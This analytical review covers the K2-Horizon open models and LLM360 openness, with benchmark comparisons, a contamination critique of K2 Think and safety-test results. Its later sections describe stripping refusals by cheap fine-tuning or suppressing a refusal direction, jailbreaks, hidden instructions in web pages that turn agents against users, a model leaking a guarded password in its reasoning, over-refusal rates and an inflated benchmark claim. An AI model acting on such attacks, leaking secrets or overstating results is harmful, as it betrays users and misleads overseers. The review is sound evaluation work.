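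IFM didn't check most of the synthetic solutions. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of correct reasoning, so discarding it would do more harm than good. This is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but if the generator keeps making the same mistake, the new model will probably learn it.

IFM also took a risk in choosing its data mix. In trial runs with 1.5 billion weights, a mix with many instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 on 13 tests, and a mix with more web text averaged 36.6. IFM then fitted curves to the results of dozens of small models. These predicted the opposite order at about 32 billion weights, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. IFM chose the web-heavy mix but did not test both at full size, so the reversal may not be real.

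The flagship's training was much less stable than K2-65B's. During pretraining, IFM had to roll back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and it got past the problem only after IFM went back to an earlier one.

### Mixture-of-value attention

The 36-billion-weight model has a new component, which IFM calls mixture-of-value attention. Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each earlier token supplies a key, which helps determine how relevant it is, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Normally, a layer computes all its values with the same matrix, or table of weights.

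IFM's version has 64 such matrices. For each token, a router picks four and blends their results:

v = Σ pᵢ · f(xWᵢ)

Here x is the model's current representation of the token, Wᵢ is one of the four chosen matrices, pᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Without f, the four matrices would combine into a single matrix. The model stores only the blended value, so it needs no more memory for past tokens than ordinary attention does.

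At the end of pretraining, this model scored between 1.2 and 3.7 points below the 32-billion-weight model on four tests, while using about a seventh as many weights per token. This doesn't show how much the new attention contributes, because the model also uses ordinary experts, which are known to save computing, and a new kind of gate on the attention output. To isolate its effect, IFM would have to compare the model with one that differs only in how it computes values.

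### How K2-Horizon compares with other models

After mid-training, IFM used reinforcement learning to train five specialised copies of the flagship, for skills such as search and tool use, and merged their weights into one model. It then fine-tuned the merged model on tasks worked through mainly by two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Over these stages, the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.8% to 70.2%.

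The table shows some of IFM's own results for the flagship, next to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and two closed models.

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (long tasks with software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
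| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 16.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (share of facts known) | 23.0 | 24.3 | 42.7 | 40.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding wrong guesses) | 74.7 | 73.7 | 7.4 | 60.6 |

The flagship is good at using tools and at not guessing when it lacks an answer, but it is weak in advanced science. It came first on two of 18 measures and second on eight among the five open-weight models IFM compared. Kimi K3 was not among the five, even though IFM had used it as a teacher. Kimi K3 is about seven times the flagship's size, but IFM did include a model with 975 billion weights.

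The smaller models had mixed results against their rivals. The 7-billion-weight model solved 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B solved 50.8%. The 32-billion-weight model did much worse against its rivals. Qwen3.8 27B beat it by 79.8 to 62.6 on Terminal-Bench and by 48.0 to 24.1 on a simulated banking help desk.

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, combines results from several tests into an Intelligence Index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the flagship scored 47 on 3 September 2026. The 30-point gain implies that its predecessor, presumably K2-V2 or the K2 Think V2 model built on it, scored 17. A day earlier, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so the flagship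 was at least 15 points behind each of the three leading closed models.

It was also well behind the best open-weight model, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave 57 in July. The ten-point gap is approximate because the firm often revises its index and may have changed it slightly between July and September. The firm made two more revisions in the four days after K2-Horizon's release, according to the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

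K2-Horizon's score of 47 can't be compared with scores from later in the year, because in late October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a fifth version of the index with several new tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model with 46. K2-Horizon's higher score on the older tests doesn't mean that it is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

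## Whether full openness makes models easier to check and safe to release

LLM360 argues that publishing everything lets outsiders study how a model came to behave as it does and check what its developers say about it, and that doing so adds little danger. There is good evidence that openness helps people study and check models. The claim about danger was convincing for K2-65B but is weaker for K2-Horizon.

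Eric Xing is the last author of the 2023 paper and of the papers on K2-65B and K2 Think, so their arguments are also his. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues argued that anyone planning to use a model could first inspect its training data for bias, and that researchers could use the published training run to design better guardrails. The risks they named were mostly social, such as stereotypes, discrimination and the neglect of some languages. Most objections to open release are instead that models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and inspecting the training data does little to prevent that.

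### What Amber's checkpoints revealed

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, which is a privacy problem if the text contains personal details. Liu and colleagues measured how this develops in Amber as part of Analysis360, their collection of code and results for studying the models. They took 1,000 sequences from each of the 360 data chunks, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and let it write the next 32. The memorisation score, which they took from earlier work on Pythia, is the share of those tokens that match the original:

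score = matching tokens ÷ 32

A model that gets 24 of the 32 right scores 0.75, and one that reproduces the whole passage scores 1.

More than 1% of the sequences sampled from Amber's training data scored 1, and the share grew during training. Each checkpoint had memorised the most recent data best. Memorisation of a given chunk fell slightly once training moved on to other data, then rose again, perhaps because the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Different checkpoints also tended to memorise the same sequences.

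The 1% includes licence notices and other boilerplate, so it doesn't measure how much private text Amber would output. The finding about recent data is more interesting, because it depended on what LLM360 had published. Anyone with a finished model and its training text can measure total memorisation, but they also need the checkpoints and the order of the data to see when the model learned and forgot a passage.

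The team also ran standard tests on all 360 checkpoints. Amber's scores on common sense and school science rose throughout training, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to fall. This may be because a model that gets better at imitating web text also repeats more of the errors in it.

Outside researchers have used the checkpoints too. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on Amber's internal activity at different points in pretraining. Even at early checkpoints, long before any safety training, the classifiers could distinguish toxic text from harmless text. The researchers then used activity recorded from pretraining checkpoints to steer the chat model towards more trustworthy answers.

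Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from Amber and two OLMo models for *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Their clearest result came from OLMo-1B, which isn't an LLM360 model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one stopped at 2.3 trillion. They concluded that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to later changes in its weights. This could matter for safety, since developers usually add safeguards by fine-tuning.

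*Jais 3* (2026) reuses the K2-Horizon models more than it studies them. Its developers trained the finished models further on Arabic, mixing in K2-Horizon's own mid-training data, a common way to keep a model from losing older skills. Average scores in Arabic rose by 9 to 35 points. The developers wrote that others could repeat the work because every part of the starting point is public. This claim is a little too generous, since outsiders would first have to regenerate the mid-training data.

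### K2 Think and Guru

The best test of whether openness lets people check a developer's claims reflected badly on LLM360 itself. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and said it outperformed flagship models 20 times larger.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) built K2-Think from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They first fine-tuned Qwen on a public dataset of worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning using Guru, a dataset from LLM360's Reasoning360 project.

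Guru has nearly 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Software can mark the answers, for instance by comparing a number with the correct one or running the model's code on test cases. The training algorithm uses these marks as rewards.

Guru's developers used it to test whether training in one domain helps in others. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on them directly. The developers attributed this to pretraining, which includes plenty of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning can draw out skills the models already have. This is plausible, but the experiments used Qwen models, and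 Alibaba hasn't published the pretraining data that would show how much of each domain they were trained on.

Guru made a modest difference in K2 Think. Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model by about 5% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Applied directly to Qwen, it improved the score by nearly 40%, but the result was still well below the fine-tuned model's.

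In the finished system, an outside language model also wrote a plan for each problem, K2 Think wrote three answers, and an outside model chose the best by comparing them in pairs.

### The ETH Zurich critique

Soon after the launch, researchers at ETH Zurich published *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They searched K2 Think's training data for test questions and found at least 87 of the 173 olympiad problems in Omni-MATH-Hard and about 22% of the problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

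The ETH group also objected to how K2 Think was compared with other models. K2 Think used an outside planner and chose the best of three answers, while the other models answered once, without help. The K2 Think team had also run OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at medium effort, although a higher setting was available, and had used outdated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. When the ETH group ran K2 Think without help, it performed worse than other models of similar size, including GPT-OSS 20B.

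The contamination mattered more because the headline mathematics score counts every question equally across four tests, and Omni-MATH-Hard supplies 173 of the 263 questions, or 66%. The table shows how the result changes without the outside help or without the contaminated test, calculated from the scores that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Model | All four tests (%) | Without Omni-MATH-Hard (%) |
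|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with outside help | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| K2 Think alone | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 85.4 |

K2 Think beats these models only with outside help and with the contaminated test, Omni-MATH-Hard, included. On its own, it scores lower than Nemotron 32B, a model of the same size that Nvidia also built from Qwen2.5-32B. Without Omni-MATH-Hard, even the assisted version is about four points behind the two larger models. Running GPT-OSS at high effort would probably widen that gap.

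The paper also wrongly reports that K2 Think beat GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its text gives GPT-OSS 20B a score of 42.2 against K2 Think's 64.0, but its results table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.2.

Only the contamination finding depended on public training data. The ETH group could search for the test questions because K2 Think's developers had named their datasets, which anyone could download. With an ordinary open-weight model, the group could have suspected contamination but could not have counted the affected questions. It could have raised its other objections with only a candid paper and access to the rival models. Nobody outside Alibaba can run the same search on the text used to pretrain Qwen, so the true overlap may be larger.

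### What K2 Think V2 changed

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) doesn't mention the critique, but the new model deals with much of it. IFM removed questions from Guru that overlapped with its main tests and published the cleaned dataset. It built the model on K2-V2, so outsiders can also search most of the pretraining text.

The new version has more than twice as many weights as the old one. Its score rose from 81.2 to 90.4 on AIME 2025 and from 73.8 to 84.8 on HMMT, a harder student competition, according to the copy of the model card in AlphaNeural's *K2 Think V2*. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from just under 10 to 9.5.

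The card describes these scores as averages over 16 runs with one attempt each. The first K2 Think paper used the same description, even though each "attempt" involved three answers and an outside judge. But MBZUAI describes no planner or judge this time, so the scores are probably the model's own.

### Does publishing a model add danger?

Liu, Tan and colleagues acknowledged that open models carry risks but argued that K2-65B added none because Meta's Llama 3 was already available and performed better. They also expected larger open models to help researchers study safety and security at that scale.

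This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that most studies of misuse hadn't assessed it. The argument works well for K2-65B, because someone looking for a model to misuse had little reason to choose it over a stronger one.

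The argument mostly holds for K2-Horizon's flagship too. Kimi K3 is stronger overall, and GLM-5.2 is clearly better at command-line tasks and advanced science. The flagship's weakness in science is reassuring because scientific knowledge is people's main concern about models and biological or chemical weapons.

The risk from the smaller models is harder to dismiss. The 7-billion-parameter version fixes far more real software bugs than a slightly larger Qwen model, and IFM has published compressed copies that run on personal computers. Someone who wants a capable coding agent on cheap hardware, where no company can monitor it, gains something from this release. Skill at fixing bugs overlaps with skill at finding bugs to exploit. How much danger this adds is unknown, but the existence of a better model is not adequate reassurance when that model needs a server.

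Comparing finished models also leaves out the rest of the release. Llama 3 came without its training data, whereas K2-Horizon comes with reinforcement-learning code and pipelines for generating practice tasks for agents, which could help a group train a more dangerous model of its own. LLM360 could reply that few such groups can afford the computing, and that those that can probably already have competent engineers.

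If every developer reasons this way, each release looks harmless next to the last one while the models available to everyone keep getting more capable. A single developer can fairly answer that holding back would change little as long as others publish. This problem is therefore a good reason to adopt rules that cover all developers rather than to single out LLM360.

### Weights can't be recalled, and safeguards come off

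A developer can fix a fault, block a user or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once other people have copied the weights.

The loss of control matters more because models can improve after release. IFM's later training nearly doubled the flagship's success rate on command-line tasks. Others can also keep training the published weights, so a safety test at release measures only what the model can do at that point.

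Removing safeguards is cheap. Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on a single processor for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no fine-tuning. In 13 chat models, refusals depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, and the models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed it.

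Someone who wanted to misuse K2-Horizon could skip even this step, because IFM has published checkpoints from every stage of training, including from before the final fine-tuning. Many open-weight developers also publish a version from before fine-tuning, so the difference between K2-Horizon and their models here is one of degree.

Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining may be a longer-lasting safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning the material even after up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on it. Full openness would let outsiders check that a developer had filtered its data, but the developer would have to withhold the documents it removed.

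### IFM's safety tests of its chat models

IFM has tested its recent models for safety and published some unflattering results. K2 Think scored 0.75 out of 1 overall, but only 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks and 0.49 on recognising physical dangers. Adversa AI, a security company, reported that it had got past the model's safeguards shortly after launch.

IFM tested K2-V2 on 14,700 prompts from 72 datasets and judged 86.4% of the responses desirable. The model was safe more than 95% of the time on most kinds of risk. Many of its failures came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

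It also refused too many harmless requests, scoring 0.11 on a set of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *K2-V2* attributes this to the model being too sensitive to how requests are worded. The overall score of 86.4% therefore reflects two kinds of error, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

IFM also compared the model's visible reasoning with its final answers. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret. It sometimes withheld the password from its answer but wrote it in its reasoning, so a product that displays the reasoning would reveal it.

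MBZUAI announced that K2 Think V2 had solved the problem of excessive refusals and turned down 89.5% of requests to write exploits (programs that attack software flaws). The model scored 83% on privacy and physical safety, where MBZUAI rated the remaining risk "Critical".

K2-Horizon's flagship and K2-V2 both averaged 0.901 on a newer suite of 88 chat tests. The flagship refused fewer harmless requests but was easier to jailbreak, scoring 0.918 on jailbreak resistance against K2-V2's 0.967. *K2-Horizon* warns against treating either model as simply "safer".

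IFM also ran four tests about the UAE, which don't count towards the 0.901 average. The flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests involving subjects such as government bodies, the royal family and critical infrastructure, compared with 96% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IFM says the other models lack the regional context to recognise some of these requests as harmful. That may be right, but IFM's inventory of released files doesn't list the prompts, so it is hard to tell whether IFM counted any legitimate criticism as harmful. IFM wanted balanced answers to a separate set of leading questions about the UAE, but the flagship refused 12% of them and K2-V2 refused 29.5%.

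### K2-Horizon is much less safe as an agent

An agent uses tools to do things such as browse websites, edit files or run code. IFM gave K2-Horizon and three rivals the same tools and tested them in sealed environments on 254 harmful tasks and 57 harmless ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged most of the results. The first three rows of the table show the share of harmful tasks in which the model provided no usable help.

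| Tasks | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from the user (%) | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Harmful instructions hidden in web pages or files (%) | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| All harmful tasks (%) | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Harmless tasks completed (%) | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

The results on hidden instructions are the most worrying, because they show how an agent can be made to act against a user who has asked for nothing wrong. K2-Horizon gave the attacker usable help in 25 of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions. With so few tasks, its small gap with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek is not meaningful, but GLM-5.2's lead is larger.

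K2-Horizon did best on openly harmful requests and worst when the harm was in the action itself. It fully refused 30% of malicious tasks involving files, while GLM-5.2 refused 85%. IFM calls this "shallow safety", meaning the model reacts more to alarming words than to what it is about to do.

Larger K2-Horizon models weren't consistently safer as agents than smaller ones, so IFM blames its training recipe. Full openness should let others test such a claim by changing the recipe for a small model and measuring the effect, but they would first have to regenerate much of the later training data.

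IFM published these results in November, two months after it released the weights. It recommends that a person approve an agent's consequential actions and that users restrict the agent's access to files and code. It also concludes that the tests don't support unattended use of any of the six models. This guidance is unusually frank, but IFM can't enforce it on anyone who has downloaded the models.

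In the tests, no attacker adapted to the model's defences, so real attacks would probably succeed more often. IFM also didn't test whether the models deceive people or could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument that K2-Horizon adds little to the danger from such weapons therefore rests on its weak science scores and the existence of stronger models.
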